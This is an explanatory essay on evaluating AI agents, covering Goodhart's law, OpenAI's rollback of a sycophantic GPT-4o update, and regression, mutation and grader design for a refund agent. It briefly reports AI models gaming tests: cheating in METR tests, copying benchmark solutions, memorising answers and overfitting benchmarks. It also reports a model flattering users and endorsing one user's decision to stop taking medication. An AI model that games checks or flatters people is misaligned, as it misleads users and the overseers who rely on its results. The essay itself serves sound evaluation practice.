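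### When a measure becomes a target

A metric that describes a system fairly well can stop doing so once people try to raise it. In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces how Keith Hoskin reworded the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularised it. The familiar version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

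*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens. The first, *regressional*, requires no mistake by anyone. When a version's measured score is its true quality plus noise, picking the version with the highest score selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise. Suppose the shop drafts ten prompts, all with a true success rate of 90%, and tests each one 200 times. The best of the ten will on average score about 93%, but it will still succeed only 90% of the time for customers.

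Picking by score is still better than picking at random if the prompts really differ. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone, and calls this variant the easiest to handle because one can discount the winner's score in advance. The shop can also rerun its winning prompt on fresh trials, which removes the luck. Measuring height more precisely won't help the basketball team, because height is an imperfect guide to skill.

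In *extremal* Goodhart, a relationship that holds over the usual range fails outside it. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than its designers allowed for. Customers may well prefer a four-minute refund chat to an eight-minute one, but an agent that finishes in 40 seconds has probably not asked which of three items arrived broken. If the old version never finished that fast, nobody could have seen the problem in its records.

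In *causal* Goodhart, somebody changes the metric without advancing the goal. Satisfied customers seldom write back, so a low rate of repeat contact suggests good service. If a shop removes the button for reopening a ticket, repeat contacts will fall, but customers will be no more satisfied. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes how the same thing could happen in training. Good answers may tend to be long because they contain more information, and training that rewards length then produces longer answers that are no better.

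*Adversarial* Goodhart involves someone with different goals. Manheim and Garrabrant cite the story, which may not be true, that British officials in India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people started breeding cobras. If the shop pays a contractor per resolved ticket, the contractor could open two tickets for one broken kettle. An AI model can also game the measure. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* considered the models in its experiments too weak to do this and warned that its results might not hold for stronger ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in METR's 2026 tests looks like an example of the behavior the paper warned about.

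In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which optimizing the measure further does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, in which it makes things worse. They prove that which form occurs depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by a very large amount. If these discrepancies are common enough, the highest scores tend to come from them, so a search for the highest score will find them.

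Adding metrics helps less here than in the earlier cases, because each new target can fail as the first did. Manheim and Garrabrant expect similar dynamics when people optimise several metrics at once. Keeping some measures out of the optimisation helps more. If the shop tunes its prompts to raise the resolution rate, it can have employees judge a random sample of conversations and never use their verdicts for tuning, so that the verdicts remain a fairly independent check.

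### Changes that look good one at a time

Two changes that are harmless separately can cause a failure together. Suppose one team gives the refund agent access to a customer's past orders, and another tells it not to make customers repeat themselves. Each change passes its tests. With both in place, a customer writes that "the kettle" arrived cracked, and the agent finds an older kettle in the order history and refunds that one without asking which kettle the customer meant.

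Testing every combination of changes quickly becomes impractical. Ten changes can form 1,013 different combinations of two or more. A team can usually test only the combination it plans to release, and that test will find the damage only if it measures what got worse.

This happened to OpenAI in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how such updates work. Developers test many small adjustments to the training process separately, then combine them into one model and evaluate it for launch. Part of the training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated kinds of response more likely. The choice of signals and their relative weights shape the model's behavior.

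The April update contained changes to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory and fresher data. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and tell them what they want to hear. People sometimes give better ratings to agreeable answers, and memory made sycophancy worse in some cases. In its post, OpenAI called this an early assessment and didn't say how much each change contributed.

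### How OpenAI came to release the update

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which it runs before users see a model, covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. Its A/B tests, which give the new model to a small number of users and compare the results with those of the old one, also suggested that the users who tried the update liked it. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users and with high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health.

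OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy, but none of the release evaluations tracked it. Staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work hadn't become part of the release process.

The A/B test was also weak because its metrics included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of ratings OpenAI had just used to train the model. Whatever the model had learned about pleasing raters would therefore tend to improve its test result too. Goodhart's law applied to both the training and the test. The forum post *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* argues more generally that companies use A/B tests to prevent regressions and can end up selecting for models that keep people coming back.

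The remaining evidence came from experienced staff, who use each new OpenAI model before launch in what the company calls "vibe checks". Some of them said the model "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. The company had to decide whether these impressions justified holding back an update with good metrics. It launched the update, mainly because the users in the test had responded well.

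The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* gives a less flattering account. It reports that a version known internally as "HH" won the A/B tests because users returned more often, and that managers approved it to favour engagement even though the team responsible for the model's tone had warned that it was too sycophantic. The two accounts disagree on how clear the warning was, and OpenAI had much less excuse if The Decoder is right.

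The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users soon posted alarming conversations. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects reports that ChatGPT endorsed one user's decision to stop taking medication and told another they were a divine messenger. OpenAI was then serving about 500 million people a week, according to its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday, the company could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began fully restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

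OpenAI then promised several changes to its process:

- It would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process.
- Problems with behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, could block a launch even when A/B tests looked good.
- Hands-on testing would carry more weight in the final decision.
- Some updates might go first to volunteers in an "alpha" phase.
- It would announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations.

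Three months later, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI hadn't published technical details of its fixes, arranged for anyone outside the company to verify them, or disclosed the thresholds a model must meet before release.

OpenAI had no metric for sycophancy, although its own rules covered it, and it followed the metrics it did have over its testers' judgment. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thinks the second mistake was the bigger one. Too few metrics can't have been the main problem, since OpenAI had dozens of things to look at. The problem also can't be explained by testing changes only one at a time, because the company tested the finished combination.

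Willison's criticism is fair, but it is easier to make in hindsight. "Slightly off" is a vague complaint, and professional testers may feel that way about many updates that turn out fine. OpenAI's post doesn't say how often that happens. Still, the company could have briefly delayed the release without abandoning it, asked the testers for the conversations that bothered them, written a few dozen similar prompts, and compared the two versions on those. This would probably have revealed the change, which ordinary users noticed within days.

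### What narrow metrics do well

Even after cases like these, a team should still use automated tests alongside its reviewers. One reason, which METR points out, is that a team can reuse the tests, run them quickly and do without human reviewers. The shop can rerun a query on its refund records after every change to a prompt, but it can't have employees read hundreds of conversations each time.

A fixed metric also makes versions comparable, because a database query applies the same rule to the old agent and the new one. People judge less consistently. The maintainers in METR's study accepted only 68% of patches that their own projects had merged, though this may be partly because they lacked some of their usual tools and were looking at old problems. A team that relied only on such judgements could measure a 32-point regression in unchanged code.

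Bad results on narrow metrics are also harder to explain away. A manager who has promised a launch date can easily dismiss a tester's remark about tone, but would struggle to dismiss a 4-point fall when the written limit is 2. A short list of metrics also needs fewer trials, because it requires less correction for false alarms.

A team can keep these advantages and still listen to its testers if it lets them block a version that met every written criterion, but not approve one that missed a criterion. OpenAI's promise to block launches on qualitative evidence is the first half of this rule.

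The drawback of the rule is that customers stay on the old version, with its own faults, during every delay. According to The Decoder, the GPT-4o version that OpenAI went back to was also somewhat sycophantic. To find out whether the delays are worthwhile, the shop can record each objection and what later came of it. After a dozen or so releases, it will have some idea of whether its testers' unease predicts real problems.

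## Building a broad regression suite

A tester's unease is easier to act on once someone turns it into test cases the team can rerun after every change. Most of a good regression suite starts this way, from checks people already do by hand or failures that have already happened.

### Collecting the first cases

According to Anthropic, teams often put off testing because they think they need hundreds of cases. It recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple cases based on real failures. Early in an agent's development, most changes have large effects, so a small suite is enough to detect them. A mature agent needs a larger suite because changes to it have smaller effects.

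The shop starts with 30 cases. Its employees already try a few conversations before each release, so the team writes those down first. Then it goes through the bug tracker and the support queue, beginning with the failures that harmed customers most. Anthropic's online academy adds a rule that every incident in live use becomes a permanent case, written by the team that handled it.

To add a complaint to the regression suite, the team has to recreate the failure as a test case. Suppose a customer wrote, "Your bot said my refund was coming two weeks ago and I've had nothing." An employee looks up the conversation and finds that the refund tool had returned an error. The team sets up a test order, makes the refund tool return the same error, and reuses the customer's messages without her personal details. The agent passes if it tells the customer that the refund failed and hands the claim to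 an employee.

Two employees then decide separately what the agent should do. If they disagree, either the case leaves out a fact or the policy is unclear, and the team has to fix that before it can blame the agent for a failure. Next, the team writes a reference solution, which for a declined claim is a polite refusal and an unchanged database. When an agent fails a case in every one of many trials, Anthropic suspects a fault in the case before one in the agent. Such a case is also useless for regression testing, because the new version can't do worse on it.

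A suite also needs cases in which the agent should do nothing. When Anthropic built web search for its Claude chatbot, it tested questions that call for a search, such as the weather, alongside questions that don't, such as who founded Apple. Getting the balance right took many rounds of changes to the prompts and the tests. *Behavioral testing for AI agents* (2026), from the software company Red Hat, gives the example of an agent that passes all its ordinary software tests and then runs a web search whenever somebody says "Hello". The shop's suite needs invalid claims for the same reason.

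Capability cases that the agent has mastered, such as the gift-card order, join the suite too.

### The refund agent's 400 cases

The shop's suite eventually grows to 400 cases in eight slices of 50.

| Slice | Example | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Small refunds | A $60 kettle arrives cracked | One $60 refund |
| Refunds above the approval limit | A $140 coat arrives torn | A refund only after an employee approves it |
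| Part refunds | Two of five items in a discounted order arrive broken | A refund of what the customer paid for those two |
| Claims to decline | A customer reports a cracked kettle after 45 days | No refund, and a correct explanation |
| Questions and greetings | A customer asks how long she has to report damage | An answer, and no refund |
| Tool faults | The refund tool returns an error | No false promise of payment |
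| Long and resumed conversations | A customer returns the next day to finish a claim | One refund, based on everything she said |
| Misuse and privacy | Somebody asks for the address on another person's order | A refusal |

In some of the cases above the approval limit, the employee says no and the agent must pay nothing. Without these cases, an agent could pass the whole slice by asking for approval and ignoring the answer.

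*How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models*, from Singapore's AI safety institute, lists ways in which a customer-service system that takes actions can go wrong. It may process the wrong refund, falsely claim to have done something, or exceed its permitted boundaries. The eight slices cover all of these, but none tests for bias, which is one of Zhou's six kinds of risk. The team therefore writes some claims in every slice twice, changing only the customer's name or language, and checks that both customers get the same treatment.

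Equal slices don't match the shop's traffic. Only 50 in every 1,000 requests are for more than $100, so a suite of 400 that copied the traffic would contain 20 of them, which is very few for testing the rule the shop cares about most. Equal slices provide 50, but the suite's overall success rate then isn't the rate customers experience. To estimate that rate, the team has to weight each slice's success rate by its share of real requests. If success on large refunds fell by 16 points and nothing else changed, the suite's overall rate would fall by 2 points, while the rate among customers would fall by only 0.8.

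### Tests that compare two related requests

Writing 400 cases by hand is slow, and for some requests the team may not know the right answer. Metamorphic testing gets around this by comparing the agent's behaviour on two related inputs. For example, the team may not know the correct refund for a complicated gift-card purchase, but it knows that the amount shouldn't change when the customer lists the broken items in a different order. If it does change, at least one of the amounts is wrong.

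Bhardwaj describes several such relations for agents. Shuffling the documents an agent retrieves shouldn't change the facts in its answer, nor should shuffling its list of tools when the task has a clear solution. Adding a little irrelevant text shouldn't change the verdict. The shop can add its own relations, such as that a customer who asks twice for the same refund should still get only one payment. Some changes should alter the result, so the team can also check that a claim made on day 29 succeeds and the same claim on day 31 fails.

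Paraphrases are the simplest variation to produce, and they are useful because some models that Rabanser and colleagues tested did noticeably worse on reworded instructions. But an employee has to check that each paraphrase keeps the facts. For example, changing "My kettle arrived cracked" to "My kettle is cracked" removes the detail that supports a refund under the shop's policy, since the customer might have dropped the kettle.

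Two runs can also agree and both be wrong, so these tests can't replace cases with known answers. The team also learns less from ten versions of the kettle claim than from ten different claims, because the versions tend to pass or fail together. The shop keeps a few variants of each important case and fills most of each slice with different situations.

### Broken tools and long conversations

Customers sometimes use the agent when the order database is slow or the payment service is down. To test how the agent handles these problems, the team replaces a real tool with a stand-in that fails on command. *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) describes one such test, which makes the stand-in return an error or malformed data and checks whether the agent recovers.

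The most damaging fault for the shop may be a refund tool that makes the payment and then times out before confirming it. An agent that tries again will pay the customer twice, but one that looks up the order first will see that the refund already exists. No test with working tools would reveal this difference. When the test includes the timeout, the grader only has to count the refunds in the database.

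Other failures appear only in long conversations. As the history grows, a harness may condense it or drop the oldest messages. In one of the shop's cases, the customer mentions at the start that she has already accepted a $20 credit for a chipped $60 teapot. Forty messages later, after several questions about other orders, she asks for a refund on the teapot. The right amount is $40, but an agent that no longer has her first message will probably pay $60.

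Resumed conversations test a different part of the stored data. The coat customer might leave while her $140 claim is pending and come back the next morning, after an employee has approved it. The agent should then pay her once, without making her start again or asking for a second approval.

### Generating scenarios automatically

*Evaluating Compound AI Systems through Behaviors, Not Benchmarks* (Bhagat, Shastry and colleagues, 2025) presents software that automates much of the test writing for systems that answer questions from documents and tables. The software first generates test specifications, each describing a situation and what the system should do in it. It then picks a varied set, based on how much the specifications differ in meaning and how much of the source documents they cover. Graph-based pipelines turn these into concrete test cases, using either text or tables.

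The selection relies on a *submodular* score, which means that a case adds less value when the set already contains more. In symbols, if *A* is a smaller set contained in a larger set *B*, and *x* is a new case outside both, then

*f*(*A* ∪ {*x*}) − *f*(*A*) ≥ *f*(*B* ∪ {*x*}) − *f*(*B*)

where *f* is the score of a set. For the shop, a first case about a late claim would add a lot to the score. A fifth one would add little, so the software would prefer a case about, say, a customer who has lost her order number.

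Bhagat and colleagues tested several leading models on material from two collections of conversational questions, QuAC and HybriDialogue. The models failed the generated cases about twice as often as cases from human-curated collections. The researchers conclude that their method finds failures that the usual metrics miss.

A higher failure rate doesn't by itself show that generated cases are better tests. They might expose more faults in the system, but they might also just be harder or contain mistakes in the expected answers. A regression suite also needs cases that the old version passes, and the failure rate doesn't measure how well a case detects a later loss. *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (2025), a survey of systems that combine models with other parts, notes that the method covers only conversational question answering based on retrieved information. The method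 could therefore help the shop with its questions slice, but it hasn't been shown to generate good tests of payments. Bhagat and colleagues present their method as a complement to standard benchmarks. The shop can use a model to draft scenarios for every slice, as long as two employees check each draft against the refund policy before adding it to the suite.

### Breaking the agent on purpose

Even a suite of 400 careful cases can leave some behaviour untested. Mutation testing looks for these gaps by deliberately damaging copies of the system, called *mutants*, and rerunning the tests on them. If the results get clearly worse, the suite has detected the mutant, and if they don't, the team has probably found behaviour that nobody is testing.

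Engineers have long done this with ordinary programs, for instance by deleting a line of code. Bhardwaj proposes twelve kinds of damage for agents:

- **Prompt:** replace a word with a synonym, reorder the instructions, add distracting text, or drop an instruction.
- **Tools:** remove a tool, reorder the list, or put misleading information in a tool's description.
- **Model:** swap in a comparable model or an older, weaker one.
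- **Context:** cut the input short, add irrelevant documents, or reorder its parts.

Some of these mutants may behave exactly like the original, as when the agent treats "reimburse" and "refund" alike. No test could detect such an *equivalent* mutant, so the team leaves it out of the score:

mutation score = mutants detected / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

Suppose the shop creates 20 mutants, judges two equivalent, and detects 15 of the other 18, for a score of 83%. Bhardwaj would presume a mutant equivalent if repeated trials on several scenarios showed no significant difference. This is risky if the scenarios come from the suite itself, because the team would then be excluding from the score the mutants its suite can't detect. Reading the change is a useful check, since substituting a synonym may well be harmless, but the team shouldn't presume that removing an approval rule is.

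The three undetected mutants are more useful than the score. In one, the team changed the refund deadline from 30 days to 35. All 400 cases still passed because every late claim in the suite came at least 40 days after delivery, so the team adds a claim made on day 32. *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* includes a similar mutation in which a developer silently relaxes a policy. Its experiments also show that the mutation score can be low even when coverage is high, where coverage is the share of a workflow's agents, tools and connections that the tests exercise. The shop's late claims had already exercised the policy tool many times without revealing the wrong deadline.

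Anthropic's academy gives an invented example of a dropped instruction. An insurer's coding agent has a standing instruction not to log the contents of responses. Somebody deletes that line to shorten the file, which looks safe because other safeguards already block every field marked as personal. The agent then logs an unmarked free-text field containing a customer's name and phone number. Four of the case's five checks still pass, including the privacy script, and only a check written for that instruction fails.

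A language model can also look directly for gaps in a test suite. In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026), a model receives a programming problem, a correct solution and the existing tests, and has to write a broken solution that still passes those tests. A larger set of tests then checks whether the solution is broken. The work concerns ordinary code, but the shop could borrow the idea by asking a model for prompt changes that would make the agent overpay without failing any current case.

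Running 20 mutants through 400 cases once each takes 8,000 trials. Bhardwaj estimates that a team could cut the number of trials by 85% if it used only the most informative 30% of mutation types and stopped each comparison as soon as the result was clear. He assumes that stopping early would halve the trials.

*Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* cites earlier research showing that, for ordinary software, a suite's mutation score is a useful guide to whether it will detect real faults. But Bhardwaj says that nobody has tested this link for agents at scale. His own experiments can't settle the question, because the success rate stayed at 100% throughout his cost comparison, leaving no drop to detect, and he was still preparing experiments with deliberate regressions. The shop should therefore use its 83% score to identify three gaps to investigate, but shouldn't assume that the suite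 will catch 83% of future regressions.

### What to rerun when money is short

The cost of running the full suite depends mostly on how much work each trial involves. Bhardwaj's 7,605 trials cost $227, or about 3 cents each, but most were short exchanges. He estimates that a complex trial on a leading model costs $5 to $15. At those prices, one pass through the shop's 400 cases could cost from $12 to $6,000, not counting repeats to allow for randomness.

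Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026) tested CASPER, a way to find the affected parts of a suite without rerunning all of it. They used a coding agent working on the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. CASPER starts with a full run of the old version and calculates ten figures from each transcript, such as the share of steps the agent spent on testing and how closely it followed the planned order of work.

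It then forms slices by evolutionary search, which starts with random groupings, then combines and slightly alters the better ones over thousands of rounds. A good grouping puts cases with similar figures together, keeps the slices distinct from one another, and makes the old version's results within each slice as uniform as possible. Muse and colleagues got 52 or 60 slices, depending on the version, of 5 to 19 cases each. On average, at least 97% of the cases in a slice had the same result, compared with 74% to 84% for two standard clustering methods.

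After a change, CASPER runs only one to four cases from each slice on the new version. A classifier trained on earlier changes then predicts whether the slice has regressed, improved or stayed the same, based on the change in failures and the share of the slice that was run. CASPER lists the predicted regressions first. Within each of the three groups, it ranks slices by how much their estimated success has shifted, using a second model's estimates based on the ten figures.

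The first pass therefore needs 52 to 240 trials instead of 500. Muse and colleagues measured how early the regressed slices came up in the list, but not the saving in money. On a score that rewards finding those slices early, CASPER beat a random order by 7.7% to 49.5%. The gain was smallest with one case per slice after a switch to a different family of models.

On changes it hadn't seen in training, the classifier recognised between 66% and 88% of the regressed slices, so anyone who relied on it to approve a release would miss between about an eighth and a third of them.

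Even these figures need caution. The researchers tried four changes in one field and tested the ranking on sets in which half the slices had regressed, although the real share was between 13% and 25% for three of the four changes. They also counted any rise in failures as a regression, even one extra failure among five cases. Because the search tends to select slices with uniform results, many contain only cases that the old version solved. Such a slice can't improve, and a single unlucky run can make it look worse. One new prompt raised the agent's overall success rate from 37.8% to 62.4%, while 12 of 60 slices got worse by this count, some perhaps by chance.

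To use CASPER, the shop would need new figures suited to refund conversations and full results from several past changes. For now, a simpler plan is enough. After each small change, the team runs all 50 cases above the approval limit and ten randomly chosen cases from each of the other seven slices, for a total of 120 cases, or 30% of the suite. If a change breaks 5 of the 50 cases in a sampled slice, the sample will miss all five 31% of the time, so the team still runs all 400 cases before a release. Red Hat likewise runs its agent tests nightly because they are too slow and expensive to run on every change.

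### Objections to broad suites

One objection to regression suites is that cases based on past failures protect against repeating them, but a new model can fail in ways nobody has recorded. Metamorphic tests and generated scenarios help, though people still have to choose the relations to test and the source material for the scenarios.

Exploratory testing covers some of what remains. Two employees might spend an afternoon on each new version, pursuing a loose aim such as getting paid twice and following up anything odd. *Position* (2026), a paper on behavioural tests for agents, similarly argues for probing an agent's actions, context and strategy as well as its results. When the employees find a failure, they turn it into a test case that the next version has to pass.

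It is unknown how well a broad suite protects customers. Bhagat and colleagues counted failures, Muse and colleagues measured the order of a list, and Bhardwaj had no falls in success to detect, so none of them shows how many regressions such a suite would keep out of live use. The shop can collect its own evidence by comparing the regressions it catches before release with those it discovers afterwards, as Anthropic's academy recommends, though this leaves out regressions that nobody notices.

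Broad suites also take people's time. If checking a case against the current policy takes ten minutes, checking all 400 takes about 67 hours. Red Hat advises teams that add tools every week or keep rewriting their prompts to wait until the agent is more stable, because expected answers go out of date faster than they become useful. This is sensible for a prototype, but an agent that pays out real money needs test cases for approvals from the first day, however often the rest of it changes.

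More seriously, a suite can lock in behaviour that ought to change. If every difference from the old version counts as a failure, engineers will avoid improvements or stop trusting the tests. Anthropic advises against requiring an agent to call its tools in a fixed order, since agents often find valid approaches that the test's author didn't expect. The shop should test for a specific order only when a rule requires it, such as approval before payment.

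Before testing a deliberate change, the team writes down which results should change. Suppose the shop raises the approval limit to $150, and 14 of its cases involve refunds between the old limit and the new one. The team lists those 14, records why their expected results are changing, and keeps the expected results for the other 386 the same. If a $300 refund then goes out without approval, the team can't later call it an intended change, because that case wasn't on the list.

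The team also needs rules for retiring cases. It can remove a case if the policy no longer requires the behaviour, if another case tests the same thing, or if the case itself is faulty. It should never remove a case just because the new version fails it. A long run of passes isn't enough reason either, because the kettle case may pass for two years before somebody breaks the behaviour it tests. If money is tight, the team can run consistently passing cases less often.

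It is less obvious who should apply these rules. Red Hat assigns the cases to the agent's author, who knows the agent best but may be tempted to drop a case that is delaying a release. Anthropic found it most effective to have a dedicated team own the testing infrastructure while product teams and subject experts write most of the cases. A small company can't afford a dedicated team, but it can require a second employee to approve the removal of any case.

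The last objection is Goodhart's law again. Engineers who see the same 400 cases every week will adjust the prompt until those cases pass, and the agent may do no better on anything else. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) shows that agents can overfit benchmarks in many ways, doing well on the test by exploiting its particular features. The agent itself may also come across the answers, so the testing procedure in Anthropic's academy deletes the checks from the agent's working copy before each run.

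The shop holds out another 80 cases, ten for each slice, which nobody may use for tuning. If success on the main suite rises by 5 points over several releases while success on the held-out cases rises by only 1, much of the apparent improvement probably comes from fitting the tests. Once an engineer rewrites the prompt to fix a failed held-out case, that case is no longer held out, so the team has to move it to the main suite and write a replacement.

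Held-out cases can't reveal what the whole team has overlooked, because the same employees wrote them and the other cases from the same records. If nobody thought of customers who write on behalf of an elderly parent, neither set includes them, and the agent can have similar success rates on both sets while turning away every such customer.

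## Grading runs without mistaking grader faults for regressions

A test case can cover the right behaviour and still be useless if the grader scores it wrongly. When the refund agent's pass rate falls after a change, the team can't tell from the pass rate alone whether the agent got worse or the grader made different mistakes. A grader can also hide a real regression by passing runs that should fail.

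### What code, models and people can check

| Grader | What it can verify for the refund agent | Cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | The database holds one $60 refund, and approval came before payment | Almost nothing per run | Failing a valid result in an unexpected form |
| Model | The agent gave the right reason for declining a claim, and did so politely | One or more model calls per run | Giving different verdicts on the same run, or favouring a style |
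| Person | The customer got a fair answer, even in a situation nobody foresaw | Minutes of work per run | Lapses, tiredness and disagreement |

Anthropic recommends grading with code wherever that works, with models where it doesn't, and with people mainly to check the other two. If an employee needs three minutes to read a conversation, one pass through the shop's 400 cases takes 20 hours. Anthropic also suggests letting a model grader answer "Unknown" when it lacks the information to decide. It suggests using a separate grader for each quality, so the shop would have one model grader for the reason given and another for tone.

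Human graders set the standard for the others, but they make mistakes too. BIRD is a benchmark in which models turn questions into database queries. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) describes widespread errors in one part of BIRD, even though its makers had used double-blind annotation followed by expert review. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) found that annotators had marked some coding tasks as clearly described when the key information was behind a web link that the models couldn't open.

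Model graders tend to make the same mistakes, and a majority vote can't correct an error that most of them share, so polling several helps less than one might expect. In an experiment in *Taxi* (2026), four agents using different models judged whether 2,737 security warnings about code were genuine. All four were wrong on 574 of them, compared with about 120 if their errors had been independent. Nearly half of the shared errors came from a single code repository, but without it the overlap was still almost five times what independent errors would produce. These agents judged code, so the figures may not carry over to conversations about refunds.

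### When the path matters

Grading the outcome is usually enough, but not when a rule governs how the agent reaches it. Suppose the shop's policy requires the agent to confirm that the customer placed the order before issuing a refund. In one trial, the agent refunds the $60 for the kettle to the right person without asking anything. The database is correct, but the trial fails because the agent would have paid a stranger just as readily.

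For this reason, Rabanser and colleagues checked the full transcripts of their customer-service runs for unauthorised changes, wrong amounts, missing identity checks and agents that let customers talk them out of following the policy.

Code can check some paths. Kohl and colleagues record a trace of each turn, with an entry for every operation, such as calling a tool or reading the agent's memory. They then write assertions, lines of code that fail the test when the trace differs from what they expect. If the shop's agent confirms identity through a tool, an assertion can require that call to come before the refund. If the agent asks questions in the chat instead, a model or a person has to read the conversation to check.

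The steps an agent takes also matter when it can pass a test without doing the work. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro, a set of coding problems, after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories.

A failed outcome can also be misleading. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes an agent that makes the right plan and uses the right tools before an outside service times out. Unless the test case is meant to include the timeout, the team should record it as a fault in the test environment and rerun the trial. The team must apply the same rule to both versions, or it will end up rerunning failures only for the version it prefers.

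### Faults in published benchmarks

Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce the results of published research. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader had rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness that made an exact match impossible. After the fixes, and with a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%. Anthropic doesn't say how much of the 53-point gain came from the grading and how much from the harness, and it was correcting a test of its own model. The 95% isn't comparable with another model's score under the old grader, because the test has changed.

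The customer-service benchmark τ-bench is closer to the shop's situation. Rabanser and colleagues dropped 24 of its 50 airline tasks because of errors that Cuadron and colleagues had found in 2025, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. Across the board, agents were clearly more accurate on the 26 sound tasks. Their stated confidence also matched their results better, because an agent that confidently gets a task right looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. Consistency and robustness didn't reliably improve, so faulty tasks can distort some metrics much more than others.

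Two audits by OpenAI show how hard such faults are to remove. SWE-bench Verified came from a clean-up in which three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems and OpenAI kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests demanded a particular implementation. One problem's tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the problem description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the description hadn't asked for.

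These percentages don't apply to all 500 problems, because OpenAI chose ones that o3 often failed. But about 82 faulty problems is already 16% of the benchmark. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning drew on the project's release notes, which it had evidently seen in training, so a higher score on such a task measures memory.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited that too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. Investigator agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken, while panels of five engineers judged 249 broken. The unflagged tasks didn't get this review, so more tasks may be broken.

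Some faults let bad work through. For 9.4% of the tasks, more engineers chose inadequate test coverage as the main problem than chose any other, compared with 4.1% for the agents. The best models had passed 80.3% of the benchmark's tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, these models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, because the tests accepted incomplete fixes or because the models met hidden requirements through guesswork or memorization.

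The shop can easily make a similar mistake. In three of its eight slices (claims to decline, questions and greetings, and misuse and privacy), the correct number of refunds is zero. If the graders only query the database, an agent that crashes at the first message will pass all 150 of those cases, or 37.5% of the suite. The team can find the weak graders by running such an agent. Every case it passes needs another check, such as whether the customer received a correct explanation.

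Grader faults that depend on how an agent behaves are more dangerous than faults that fail both versions every time, which only waste a case. Anthropic reports that METR found several tasks in which agents were told to reach a stated score but passed only if they exceeded it. Claude lost marks for following the instructions, while models that ignored the stated goal did better. A team that replaced one of those models with Claude would have seen an apparent regression on these tasks, even though the new agent followed instructions better.

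### How an imperfect grader hides a fall

Suppose a model grader passes 90% of good runs and wrongly passes 20% of bad ones. If the old agent really succeeds in 90% of its runs, the grader will on average pass

0.9 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 83%

of them. If the new agent succeeds in only 85%, the grader will pass

0.9 × 85% + 0.2 × 15% = 79.5%.

A true drop of 5 points therefore looks like a drop of 3.5. Each good run that turns bad lowers the expected number of passes by only 0.7, because the grader passes a fifth of bad runs and fails a tenth of good ones. The shop's criterion allows overall success to drop by at most 2 points. A true drop of 2.5 points breaks the criterion but appears as 1.75, so the new version would seem to pass even with unlimited trials.

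The team can undo the distortion if it knows how often the grader errs. Write θ for the true success rate, *p* for the share of runs the grader passes, *q*₁ for the probability that it passes a good run, and *q*₀ for the probability that it fails a bad one. Here *q*₁ is 0.9 and *q*₀ is 0.8. The expected score is

*p* = (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)θ + (1 − *q*₀)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1).

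For the two agents, the formula recovers the true rates: (0.83 − 0.2)/0.7 = 90% and (0.795 − 0.2)/0.7 = 85%. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model graders. The denominator, often written *J*, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that passes good and bad runs equally often. As *J* approaches 0, the correction magnifies small errors in the inputs.

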